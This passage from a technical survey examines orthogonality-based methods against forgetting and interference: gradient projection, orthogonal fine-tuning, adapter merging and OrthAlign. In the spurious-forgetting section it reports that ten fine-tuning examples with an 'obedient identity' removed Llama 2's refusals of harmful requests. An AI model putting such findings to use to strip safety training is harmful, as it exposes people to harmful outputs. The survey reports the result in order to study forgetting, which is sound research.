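where α is the learning rate and the columns of U are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with eigenvalue zero. In practice, the null space is only approximate, as in AlphaEdit. According to *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for continual learning, the method accepts every direction whose singular value is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest. The paper on the library says that such updates "strictly avoid interference", but this is true only of an exact null space.

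A threshold of 97% leaves up to 3% of the energy unprotected, which can be about 17% of the length of a typical input. Some inputs can be much less protected, since the threshold applies to the whole sample. Suppose 97 of 100 stored activations are (1, 0) and the other three are (0, 1). The direction (1, 0) holds 97% of the energy, so GPM stores only that direction. The other three inputs, which might be the only examples of a rare but important case, get no protection.

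Saha and colleagues used thresholds of 95% for the first layer and 99% for the others on shuffled MNIST. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found that a higher threshold reduced both the changes in old activations and the forgetting. Their main results follow, with forgetting measured as the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks by the end of training.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Accuracy with GPM | Forgetting | Accuracy with joint training |
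|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled MNIST | 10 | 93.9% | 3 points | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 72.5% | 0 points | 79.6% |
| miniImageNet | 20 | 60.4% | 0 points | 69.5% |
| Five different datasets | 5 | 91.2% | 1 point | 91.5% |

In the same comparison, OGD reached 82.6% on shuffled MNIST and lost 14 points to forgetting. GPM's results were very good for a method that stores no old data, but the last three benchmarks were favorable because the network had a separate output layer for each task and was told which one to use. On CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, GPM forgot almost nothing, so its gaps of 7 and 9 points to joint training must come from learning the tasks less well in the first place.

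*Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* reports that Adam-NSCL lost 3.0 points of accuracy to forgetting on ten CIFAR-100 tasks and 7.2 points on 25 TinyImageNet tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an older method that penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, lost slightly less, at 2.8 and 6.7 points. Adam-NSCL was still 4 to 7 points more accurate overall, so its advantage came from learning new tasks better.

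### Shared inputs and shrinking room

Projection can block learning completely when tasks share inputs. If an input x of the new task already lies in the span of M, its gradient after projection is δxᵀ − δxᵀMMᵀ = 0, and the layer can't learn anything from it. This would happen if a network learned to name the animals in a set of photographs and then had to learn to say whether the same photographs were taken indoors. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) points out that orthogonal projection methods struggle or break down when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially.

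Tasks with very different inputs avoid this problem but use up the available directions faster. Saha and colleagues found that after the network had learned the five different datasets, GPM had closed off 78% of the gradient space. Once that share reaches 100%, the network can't learn anything new.

Strict projection also prevents useful transfer. It rules out changes that would improve an old task, as Hess and colleagues note, and it stops a new task from adjusting features that it could share with an old one. In *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023) therefore unlock the protected directions closest to the new task's main gradients and penalize weight changes along them. This gives up zero-change protection in those directions to improve learning. An earlier method, TRGP, avoids this tradeoff by storing separate scaling matrices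 for each task, but Yang and colleagues found that after 20 miniImageNet tasks it needed about 50 times as many parameters as the original network.

The choice of optimizer can also weaken the protection. Most language models are trained with Adam, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running measure of that entry's recent size. Suppose the protected input is (0.6, 0.8) and the projected gradient is (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to it. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size, so the update points along (1, −1). The inner product of (1, −1) with the protected input is −0.2, so the update is no longer orthogonal to that input. Projecting Adam's update instead of the gradient would restore orthogonality.

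In *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem with partial projection, which shrinks the gradient along old directions without removing it. If the projection halves the gradient there, Adam's divisor also halves, so the step returns to roughly its full size. They measured an effective learning rate 2.14 times as high as with a divisor computed from the original gradient, close to the predicted factor of 2.

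They then trained a language model with 256 million parameters on eight kinds of text, chosen so that the tasks overlapped heavily. On their measure of forgetting, the model scored 13.2 without protection and 12.5 with Adam-NSCL, so projection hardly helped. Replaying 0.5% of the old data lowered the score to 11.6. The best result, 9.4, came from computing the divisor from the original gradient and weakening the projection whenever the new gradients overlapped strongly with the old ones. Changing only the divisor gave 14.1, worse than no protection. On more typical sequences of text, ordinary projection did help, lowering forgetting from 12.6 to between 10 and 11.

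### Spurious forgetting

A network's accuracy on a task can fall even when it still has the knowledge the task requires. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. They then fine-tuned it on Task 0, which consisted of questions about the same people. The model had to learn how to answer questions, but it needed no new facts. Task 1 consisted of questions about 20,000 new people, so the model had to learn new facts as well.

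Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of Task 1's 62,500 steps. To find out whether the model still stored the Task 0 facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it briefly on half of the Task 0 questions and tested it on the people in the other half. The retraining data contained nothing about those people, so any correct answers had to come from facts still stored in the weights. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model from step 150, and to 96% when they retrained it from the end of Task 1. They conclude that the model had mostly kept its knowledge but lost what they call task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to the task.

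They saw the same pattern in the safety training of the Llama 2 chat model. Fine-tuning it on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals then raised the rate to about 99%.

Zheng and colleagues measured the angles between the directions in which weight updates from different training stages changed the layers' outputs. The first 150 steps of Task 1 used nearly the same directions as Task 0, which fits the idea that they were undoing Task 0's changes. Later steps used nearly orthogonal directions, especially in the lower layers. Because these later updates came after the initial drop in Task 0 accuracy, they can't have caused it, although Zheng and colleagues blame them for the forgetting as a whole. They didn't reverse the drop either, and accuracy on Task 0 was still only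 about 20% at the end.

The activations provide clearer evidence against relying on orthogonality. Over Task 1 as a whole, their first principal component hardly moved, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that the activations changed nearly orthogonally to it, but accuracy still fell by about 80 points.

Their theory explains how this can happen in a stack of linear layers with residual connections:

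Xₗ = (Wₗ + I)Xₗ₋₁

Here the columns of Xₗ are the activations after layer l. The theory assumes that the weights and updates are small and that each update satisfies WₗᵀΔWₗ = 0. For a single layer with output Y = WX, the update shifts the output by ΔWX, and

Yᵀ(ΔWX) = XᵀWᵀΔWX = 0

so the shift is orthogonal to every original output. For example, let W have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and let ΔW have the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The output for (2, 1) changes from (2, 0) to (2, 2). The first coordinate is the same as before, so this is orthogonal-change protection. GPM would forbid the update because ΔW doesn't send the old input to zero.

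In the full stack, small weights keep each layer close to the identity, so the layers hardly change the angles. The shift then stays nearly orthogonal to the main direction of the activations, but it can accumulate. If the size of each Wₗ is at most d and that of each update at most e, the final output of L layers shifts by at most

L e (1 + d)ᴸ⁻¹ ‖X₀‖

Freezing some layers removes their contribution. Zheng and colleagues recommend freezing the lower ones, where the updates were closest to orthogonal. The theory makes this plausible, but it gives only an upper bound for a network without nonlinear layers and doesn't predict how much accuracy will fall.

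Freezing helped considerably in the biography experiment, though replaying old data worked much better.

| Method | Task 0 accuracy | Task 1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Gradient projection, best version | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| EWC | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Seven lowest layers frozen, early stopping | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of Task 0 data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

The poor result for gradient projection is not evidence against GPM, because the experiment used a different method. Zheng and colleagues ran the start of Task 1 ten times, averaged the directions in which the weights moved, and blocked movement along that average. The ten directions had an average cosine of only 0.4, so the weights could still move in many other directions that would undo Task 0.

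Freezing can also make it harder to learn new facts. With six layers frozen, the Llama 2 model complied with only 1.2% of harmful requests after the identity training, compared with 99.8% without freezing. But in a test that trained a model on 10,000 facts in ten stages, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%. Freezing only the lowest layer, and only after the first stage, raised the rate to 70.9%.

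### Tracking, selecting and changing the metric

One response to outdated gradients is to keep updating the stored directions. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2025), in *Dynamic Orthogonal Continual Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgettings*, tracked the gradient for the same examples while fine-tuning Llama 2 and found that it moved away from its original direction. Their method, DOC, can't recompute old gradients because it has no old data. They assume that different tasks mostly use the same few directions in different combinations, so DOC can track changes in those directions with data from the current task.

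At each step, DOC calculates how the adapters' outputs would change and uses this to update a running set of principal components. It then makes the gradient of each adapter's output matrix orthogonal to these components. This protects earlier learning only by keeping new changes to the outputs orthogonal to earlier ones.

After training on a sequence of 15 language tasks, LLaMA-7B averaged 73.4% accuracy with DOC, 71.9% with orthogonal adapters that use fixed directions, and 61.8% with ordinary adapters. Joint training reached 80.3%. When Zhang and colleagues stopped updating the components after the first tenth of each task, DOC's accuracy dropped to 62.4%, so nearly all of its advantage over ordinary adapters comes from continuing to update them.

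Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, project only some of the steps. They compare each new gradient with a random sample of stored ones and find the highest cosine similarity. The method leaves the step unchanged if that value is above an upper threshold, discards the step if it is below a lower one, and projects the step if it is in between. Projected steps keep OGD's first-order protection, but unchanged steps don't, because a gradient aligned with one stored gradient can still point against another.

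On five tasks that each involved telling two digits apart, selective projection averaged 80.5% accuracy and OGD averaged 68.0%. OGD kept 99.9% accuracy on the first task but reached only 42.7% on the last. On three shuffled tasks, both methods averaged about 80%, no better than ordinary training. A method that penalizes changes to important weights averaged 97% on the digit-pair tasks and 94% on the shuffled ones.

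Other methods change the inner product. The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the network's predictions. Multiplying a gradient g by its inverse gives the natural gradient, F⁻¹g, which is used to choose better steps. Yadav and colleagues applied F⁻¹ to both the new gradients and the stored ones, then used OGD's ordinary projection. Average accuracy on the 15 shuffled tasks fell from 82.7% with OGD to 32.5%.

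A likely reason is that a step orthogonal to the stored vector F⁻¹∇f can still change the old output f. Suppose ∇f = (1, 1) and F⁻¹ leaves the first entry unchanged but multiplies the second by 4. The stored vector is then (1, 4), and a small step ε(4, −1) is orthogonal to it. To first order, this step changes the old output by ε(4 − 1) = 3ε. Using the Fisher inner product for the projection would solve the problem, because the inner product of F⁻¹∇f and a step u is then (F⁻¹∇f)ᵀFu = ∇fᵀu, which is the first-order change in the output.

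Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026) use the Fisher inner product for their projection in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* and report strong results on small image benchmarks. In Hu and colleagues' text experiments, the method did slightly better than Adam-NSCL on typical sequences (10.3 compared with 10.7) but also failed when tasks overlapped heavily (12.8, compared with 13.2 without protection).

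### Replay without orthogonality

Language models can generate text that resembles their training data, so they can provide the old examples that continual learning usually lacks. Marek, Cho and colleagues (*Forgetting in Language Models*, 2026) sample such text from a model before fine-tuning it. During fine-tuning, they penalize differences between the new model's predictions on this text and the original model's. The weights can move in any direction as long as these predictions stay about the same, whereas GPM keeps every layer's output fixed on the inputs it protects.

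They first trained a very small model on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second form of addition, one after another. Without replay, it lost each earlier skill as it learned the next. Replaying examples generated by the model itself eliminated the forgetting. They then taught Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To generate text for replay, they gave the model only the start-of-text marker and let it continue. The penalty almost completely prevented losses on three tests of general knowledge and science, and self-generated text worked as well as other text used in place of the original training data.

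Replay does not guarantee that behavior on other inputs will stay the same, and its success depends on the setup. Zhang and colleagues' replay of old examples reached 62.9% on the 15 language tasks, well below the methods that used orthogonality. Marek and colleagues found that ordinary training on the substitute data caused more forgetting than no replay at all, probably because it taught the model a new kind of text. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions avoided this.

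The model also needs spare capacity. Marek and colleagues took small models trained mostly on English and trained them on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little spare capacity and could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

Even replaying all the old data doesn't prevent temporary forgetting. Hess and colleagues trained a network on five image tasks in sequence, including all earlier data each time. Accuracy on the first task still fell sharply at the start of each new task, then recovered. They then combined replay with a rule that projects a step only when, to first order, it would raise the loss on old examples. This brought no clear or consistent improvement.

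## Fine-tuning with rotations and with orthogonal adapters

Gradient projection filters the steps of ordinary training. Other methods build orthogonality into the update itself, in two unrelated ways. Orthogonal fine-tuning multiplies a weight matrix by a rotation, which preserves the lengths of its weight vectors and the angles between them. Orthogonal adapters add a separate update to the weights for each task and keep these updates orthogonal to one another. Neither constraint depends on the inputs for which the model should keep its old behavior.

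### Rotating a weight matrix

Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT), a method from 2023, replaces a pretrained weight matrix W₀ with

W = RW₀, where RᵀR = I

Training changes only R. The condition RᵀR = I means that R rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Each column of W₀ here holds the weights of one neuron, so the layer computes W₀ᵀx, and W₀ is the transpose of the weight matrix in earlier sections.

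For two neurons wᵢ and wⱼ,

(Rwᵢ)ᵀ(Rwⱼ) = wᵢᵀRᵀRwⱼ = wᵢᵀwⱼ

so OFT preserves the length of every neuron and the angle between any two. It also preserves the singular values of the matrix (the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions), because these depend only on WᵀW.

Bini, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *ETHER*, trace the design to a hypothesis that a model keeps its abilities if its hyperspherical energy stays the same. This quantity measures how evenly the neurons' directions are spread out. Scale every neuron to length one, write the result as ŵᵢ, and add up the inverse distances between all pairs:

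E = Σ 1/‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖

Two neurons at right angles are √2 apart and contribute about 0.71 to E, while two nearly parallel neurons contribute far more. Rotation preserves all the angles between neurons, so it preserves E exactly.

The outputs can still change completely. Suppose a layer has the neurons (1, 0) and (0, 1), and R turns every vector counterclockwise by 90 degrees. The neurons become (0, 1) and (−1, 0). They still have length 1 and meet at a right angle, and both singular values are still 1. But on the input (1, 3), the layer used to return (1, 3) and now returns (3, −1). If the two entries are scores for two answers, the model switches from the second answer to the first.

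Since (RW₀)ᵀx = W₀ᵀ(Rᵀx), the rotated layer returns what the original layer would return for a rotated input. The output on a protected input k stays the same if Rᵀk = k, so that R rotates only directions orthogonal to k. This condition would give zero-change protection, but OFT doesn't require it.

OFT works in practice because the rotations stay small. It computes R as (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹, where Qᵀ = −Q, and training starts from Q = 0 with a low learning rate. A 90-degree turn in two dimensions corresponds to a Q with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Bini and colleagues applied random transformations of this form to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The images degraded severely as the transformations grew, even though every transformation preserved hyperspherical energy.

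### Dropping the constraint

To test whether orthogonality contributes anything, Bini and colleagues trained a control that multiplies the weights by an unconstrained matrix. It has the same starting point and number of trainable parameters as OFT, but it doesn't preserve hyperspherical energy. They also tested two methods of their own, ETHER and ETHER+. ETHER uses orthogonal matrices that are reflections, R = I − 2uuᵀ with u of length one. ETHER+ multiplies the weights on each side by a matrix of the form I − uuᵀ + vvᵀ, which generally isn't orthogonal.

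They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on two tasks: drawing a particular subject, such as someone's dog, in new scenes, and generating an image that matches a given map of where objects should be.

| Method | Preserves energy | Similarity to subject | Overlap with map | Accuracy on map | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | Yes | 0.652 | 24.5 | 62.8 | 31.1 |
| Unconstrained control | No | 0.648 | 24.3 | 62.9 | 29.9 |
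| ETHER | Yes | 0.567 | 24.6 | 63.3 | 32.0 |
| ETHER+ | No | 0.666 | 27.3 | 68.1 | 31.0 |

Lower is better only in the last column. OFT and the control scored almost the same. ETHER+ did best on most measures, although it changed the hyperspherical energy even more than the control did. Bini and colleagues conclude that what matters is the size of the change, which ETHER and ETHER+ limit by design. The control differed from OFT at high learning rates, but both worked best over the same range of learning rates.

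These scores measure how well the model learned the new task. They are evidence against the idea that orthogonality makes fine-tuning more effective, but they don't show whether it helps the model keep its old abilities, which was the reason for preserving the energy.

A comparison on language models suggests the same conclusion, with the same limitation. *HOFT* (Moreno Arcas, Sanchis and colleagues, 2025) compares a method that multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix on each side with a variant that adds trainable scaling factors, which allow the energy to change. Across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the two averaged within 0.3 points of each other on eight tests of commonsense reasoning. Ordinary adapters were within about half a point of both.

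Moreno Arcas and colleagues present HOFT as preserving hyperspherical energy, which depends on the angles between neurons, but a two-sided rotation is guaranteed to preserve only the singular values. For example, if the neurons (2, 0) and (0, 1) are the columns of a matrix, multiplying it on the right by a 45-degree rotation leaves the singular values at 2 and 1 but mixes the columns, so the angle between them changes from 90 to about 127 degrees. The near-tie is therefore stronger evidence about fixing the singular values than about preserving the energy.

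### Merging rotated models

The case for rotations is stronger in model merging, where developers combine several fine-tuned copies of a model into one. *Orthogonal Model Merging* (Yang, Shi and Liu, 2026) starts with models trained by OFT, each with its own rotation Rᵢ. The average of rotations is generally not a rotation. For example, a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right average to the zero matrix, which would set the layer's weights to zero.

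OrthoMerge averages the matrices Qᵢ and converts the result back into a rotation. Because different tasks turn the weights in different directions, the Qᵢ partly cancel. If two of them are equally large and orthogonal to each other, their average is only 71% as large as either. OrthoMerge therefore scales the average up to match the average size of the individual Qᵢ.

Yang and colleagues merged five versions of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on science, commonsense, social situations, coding and mathematics. TIES and TSV-M in the table are existing methods that reduce conflicts between weight changes before adding them up.

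| Merging method | Result is a rotation | Average score on the five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the Rᵢ | No | 39.5 |
| Product of the Rᵢ | Yes | 40.8 |
| Average of the Qᵢ | Yes | 41.0 |
| TIES | No | 44.6 |
| TSV-M | No | 45.0 |
| OrthoMerge | Yes | 46.3 |

The five separate models averaged 44.7 on their own tasks, so OrthoMerge did slightly better than the specialists. But orthogonality accounts for the smaller part of its advantage. Keeping the result a rotation added 1.2 to 1.5 points, and correcting its size added another 5.2. Without that correction, both methods that preserve orthogonality did worse than TIES and TSV-M, which ignore it. Multiplying the rotations together preserved every angle between neurons but lowered the mathematics score to 8.6, from 17.8 before any fine-tuning.

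OrthoMerge averaged 41.8 on two tests of abilities outside the five tasks, which give some evidence about old behavior. Ordinary ways of merging the same models averaged 40.4 to 40.8. The original model scored 38.3, so none of these methods lowered the average, and there was little forgetting for OrthoMerge to prevent.

Yang and colleagues also extended the method to models fine-tuned without OFT. They find the rotation closest to each model's weight change, merge the rotations, and merge the remainder in the usual way. Adding this step to three existing merging methods changed the average score of a merged Llama 3.2 3B by −1.5 to +2.4 points. It barely reduced the largest drop caused by merging, which was in safety. The model trained for safety scored 80.5 on safety tests by itself. After it was merged with four other specialized models, the best score was 49.8 without the rotation step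 and 50.9 with it.

### Limiting rotation instead

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) sounds like further support for OFT, but its method discourages rotations that OFT allows. It builds on earlier findings that models lose general abilities when fine-tuning turns the leading singular directions of their weight matrices. With the layer computing Wx again, it adds the penalty

λ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

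to the loss. The columns of V are the input directions that W₀ stretches most, and the columns of U are the output directions to which it sends them. By default the method protects 768 of each.

To see the conflict with OFT, let W₀ have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and protect one direction on each side. Both protected directions are then the first axis, and the protected entry of W₀ is 2. A quarter turn gives RW₀ the rows (0, −1) and (2, 0), so the protected entry drops to 0. OFT allows this turn freely, but the penalty discourages it.

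If the penalty were exactly zero, then for any input x in the span of V, the change in the output, (W − W₀)x, would be orthogonal to every column of U. This would give orthogonal-change protection to the inputs that the original layer amplified most. Training only discourages violations, so the protection is approximate.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on mathematics and averaged their scores on six tests of other abilities. For Qwen2.5 3B, the average was 47.3 before training, 41.1 after ordinary fine-tuning and 42.8 with the penalty. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 54.1, 52.7 and 53.4. Llama 3.1 8B improved either way, from 41.6 to 43.3 or 43.4. All three models also did slightly better at mathematics with the penalty than without it.

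The penalty recovered about a quarter of the loss in the smallest model and about half in the 7-billion-parameter one, without reducing performance on the new task. It hardly helped the safety of the Qwen models. In the smaller one, the safety score fell from 65.9 to 60.0 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 60.8 with the penalty.

### Adapters that point in different directions

The simplest adapter has the same form as Steer2Edit's update: ΔW = baᵀ adds (aᵀx)b to the layer's output for an input x. For two such adapters, treated as long lists of weights, the inner product is

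(a₁ᵀa₂)(b₁ᵀb₂)

so their weights are orthogonal if either pair of vectors is. O-LoRA, the method of Wang and colleagues from the opening section, penalizes overlap on the output side. CoDe-LoRA's version of the constraint applies to the input side.

Adapters that are orthogonal on both the input and output sides can still respond to the same inputs. For example, if two adapters have input directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1), the input (1, 1) activates both equally.

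Orthogonal adapters still reduce forgetting. In the test with 15 language tasks described earlier, they did better than ordinary adapters but worse than joint training. This may be because an old task's adapter tends to read directions that matter for that task, so a new adapter that avoids those directions also avoids part of the old task's inputs. That would be a reason to constrain the input side. On the output side, orthogonality stops a new adapter from directly cancelling what an old one adds.

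Orthogonality between adapters helps most clearly when the adapters are merged. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Decouple and Orthogonalize* that merging works poorly when some adapters have much larger weights than others, because the large ones dominate the sum. Their method, DO-Merging, first shifts each adapter's weights to reduce the inner products between adapters, with a penalty that keeps the shifts small. This step needs no data and leaves each adapter's individual performance about the same. The method then merges the lengths and directions of the weight columns separately.

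They tested the two parts of the method separately on three sizes of an image classifier, merging adapters for eight tasks. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the adapters | 74.1% | 75.9% | 79.8% |
| With orthogonalization only | 76.9% | 78.1% | 83.0% |
| With separate lengths and directions only | 74.9% | 77.1% | 83.2% |
| With both | 77.9% | 79.2% | 84.6% |
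| Eight separate models | 88.1% | 89.9% | 93.1% |

Orthogonalization alone added 2.1 to 3.2 points. It closed between 15% and 24% of the gap between simple addition and separate models, so most of the loss from merging must have other causes. Orthogonality therefore seems to matter less than Zheng and colleagues suggest when they call it "a decisive factor". When they reversed the procedure and pushed the adapters toward one another, accuracy dropped sharply, but this shows mainly that strong overlap is harmful, and changing the weights this way may also have damaged the individual adapters.

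### Strict orthogonality between image adapters

DO-Merging makes adapters more orthogonal in their weights. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang and colleagues test a stricter condition, under which the adapters' outputs are exactly orthogonal on every input.

Orthogonal Monte Carlo Dropout adapts dropout, a technique that randomly sets some entries of a vector to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Ordinary dropout gives each adapter's output its own random mask, so some entries receive contributions from both adapters. Orthogonal Monte Carlo Dropout draws masks that never overlap. Suppose two adapters produce (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8), and the masks keep the first and last entries of the first output and the middle entries of the second. Doubling the kept entries gives (2, 0, 0, 8) and (0, 12, 14, 0). Because the masks don't overlap, the inner product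 of these outputs is zero whatever the original numbers were.

Ordinary dropout is a good control for this because it damages the outputs about as much as the other method but doesn't remove the overlap. If two independent masks each keep half the entries and double the ones they keep, both masks keep a given entry a quarter of the time, and the doubling multiplies the product of the two values by four, so the expected inner product is the same as without dropout.

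Zhang and colleagues trained 30 adapters for the image generator SDXL, each on photographs of a different object or animal. They merged every possible pair, 435 in total, and generated four images per pair with each of three methods, or 1,740 images per method. All three methods started from the same random noise, because the noise strongly affects the image. Five participants then saw reference photographs of the two subjects and a pair of generated images, and chose the image that represented both subjects better. A majority vote decided each comparison.

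The orthogonal version won 52.7% of the comparisons with ordinary dropout. With 1,740 independent comparisons, chance alone would usually keep the result within about 2.4 points of an even split, so the preference may be real, but it is tiny. It may also reflect image quality, since the orthogonal version scored slightly higher on each of five automatic quality measures.

Participants preferred simply adding the adapters, without dropout or enforced orthogonality, over ordinary dropout in 84.0% of cases and over the orthogonal version in 81.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some interference between adapters improves the image. The comparison can't establish that, because dropout itself lowers image quality and simple addition avoids it. Still, a user who wants two concepts in one picture would do better to ignore orthogonality than to enforce it this way.

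This result is compatible with the gains from DO-Merging. Adapters trained on unrelated objects may already produce nearly orthogonal outputs, which would leave little overlap for strict orthogonality to remove. Overlap could also matter more when eight adapters share a layer than when two do. The tasks also differ, since an image classifier should apply one adapter's skill at a time, while generating a picture of a dog beside a backpack requires combining two concepts. It isn't obvious that keeping the two concepts' contributions separate should help with that.

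### Training for several preferences in turn

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, apply orthogonality to a problem closer to safety. Developers want a chatbot to be harmless, helpful and truthful, but training for one of these often undoes another. OrthAlign trains for them one after another. After the first round, it decomposes the weight change as

ΔWx = Σ σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)uᵢ

where each uᵢ is an output direction, each vᵢ is an input direction, and σᵢ is the strength of the connection between them. It then confines the next round to output directions that the first round hardly used, by multiplying the gradient by a projection onto them.

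This is orthogonal-change protection, so the next round can change the layer's output on a harmful request by any amount, provided that the change is orthogonal to the main directions from the first round. Lin and colleagues' two theorems don't support their much stronger claims of "mathematically non-interfering directions" and "theoretically guaranteed conflict elimination".

One theorem states that if the updates d₁, …, dₙ are orthogonal to one another,

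‖d₁ + … + dₙ‖² = ‖d₁‖² + … + ‖dₙ‖²

This identity is Pythagoras' theorem applied to the weights, not to the outputs. Lin and colleagues take it to mean that later updates can't cancel or overwrite earlier ones, but in the outputs they can. Suppose a layer with one output receives the updates (1, 0) and (0, −1). Their squared lengths add up to 2, the squared length of their sum. On the input (1, 1), however, the first update adds 1 to the output and the second subtracts 1, so the second cancels the first.

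OrthAlign's own projection would prevent this cancellation within the layer, because it keeps the outputs of the two rounds at right angles. If one round adds (1, 0) and the next adds (0, −1), neither erases the other in that layer. But if the next layer sums the two entries, the changes cancel in its output.

The same theorem states that if each update has limited size, the layer's largest stretching factor grows at most linearly with the number of updates. This is true, but it follows from the triangle inequality, so it holds whether or not the updates are orthogonal.

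The other theorem is about a safety score g, for which higher is safer. It approximates the effect of a weight update d as

g(θ + d) ≈ g(θ) + ∇gᵀd + ½dᵀHd

where H contains the second derivatives of g. It assumes that the gradient ∇g lies in a protected subspace and that d is orthogonal to that subspace, so the middle term is zero. The conclusion is

g(θ + d) − g(θ) ≤ ½λ‖d‖²

where λ is the largest curvature outside the protected subspace. This inequality limits how much the safety score can rise. A safety guarantee would have to limit how much it can fall.

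The theorem rules out a fall in the approximate score only by assuming that H has no negative curvature, so that dᵀHd is never negative. Negative curvature is more plausible for a model that has just finished safety training, because a score near its maximum curves downward. If the score along the update is 10 − t², a step of t = 2 lowers it by 4 without violating the inequality.

Restating the theorem for a safety loss, where lower is better, would correct the direction of the bound. Upward curvature is a reasonable assumption near a minimum, and the inequality would then limit the damage to second order. The restated theorem would still be about protecting the directions in which the loss curves most, whereas OrthAlign protects the main output directions of the previous update. The theorem doesn't show that these directions are the same.

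The measured gains are large, whatever explains them. Lin and colleagues trained two models for harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in that order. The table compares OrthAlign with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

| Model | Training | Harmless | Helpful | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None of the three | 46.7% | 50.0% | 53.4% |
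| Llama 3 | DPO | 52.7% | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3 | OrthAlign | 87.3% | 71.6% | 66.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None of the three | 20.2% | 26.8% | 43.0% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 27.1% | 72.9% | 66.6% |
| Mistral 7B | OrthAlign | 78.0% | 75.5% | 65.3% |

Helpfulness is the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference. For Llama 3, OrthAlign averaged 75.2% over the three columns. The best competing method averaged 72.1%, which was closer to OrthAlign than DPO came. In a test with two preferences, adding the projection to three existing methods raised harmlessness by 22 to 31 points and also raised helpfulness.

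Other results from the same experiments show that interference remained. OrthAlign's projection was supposed to protect whichever preference was trained first. When harmlessness came first, the harmless rate fell only from 90.4% to 88.1% after helpfulness training. But when helpfulness came first, the helpful rate fell from 77.2% to 61.9% after harmlessness training. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because a model that refuses more requests will seem less helpful.

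As Lin and colleagues raised the number of directions open to the second round from 12 to 26, the harmless rate fell from 93.8% to 81.3%, even though the method chooses these directions to be orthogonal to the main ones from the first round. OrthAlign therefore also tests how much the reward on safety data would fall if the new directions became as strong as the old ones, and opens only as many as a set tolerance allows. Part of the benefit probably comes from limiting how much the second round can change overall. Confining that round to the same number of random directions would help separate this effect from that of orthogonality.

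### Tasks that use separate features

In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu and colleagues give conditions under which added updates really do leave one another's tasks alone. Task arithmetic adds the weight changes from several fine-tuned models to the original weights θ₀. Weight disentanglement is the strict standard from the opening section. For two tasks with weight changes τ₁ and τ₂, it requires

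f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + τ₁)

for every input x of task 1, and the same with the tasks exchanged.

The proof replaces the network with its linear approximation around the original weights:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

In this approximation, the effects of two updates add up. Task 2's update therefore leaves the outputs on task 1's inputs unchanged exactly when τ₂ᵀ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every such input x. Orthogonal Gradient Descent imposes much the same condition by projection. Liu and colleagues derive the condition from the assumption that the tasks use separate features. They treat each column of a weight matrix as a feature, and a task uses a feature if the output on the task's inputs is sensitive to that column. Under this assumption, task 2 changes only columns whose gradient is zero on task 1's inputs, so the product is zero.

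This condition requires one task's update to be orthogonal to another task's gradient. Orthogonality between the two tasks' updates is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet it. If the gradient on task 1's inputs is (1, 1), task 1's update (1, 0) and task 2's update (0, 1) are orthogonal, but task 2's update still changes the output on task 1.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks often share features, and the theorem doesn't apply when they do. They show that the columns of weight matrices in CLIP, a model that links images and text, mostly meet at angles close to 90 degrees, and they take this as evidence that training moves models toward the ideal. The evidence is weak, because random vectors in 768 dimensions, the width of the image model they examined, are also typically within about 2 degrees of a right angle. More persuasively, they report that several methods of task arithmetic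 consistently improve with a penalty that makes the columns of each task's update orthogonal.

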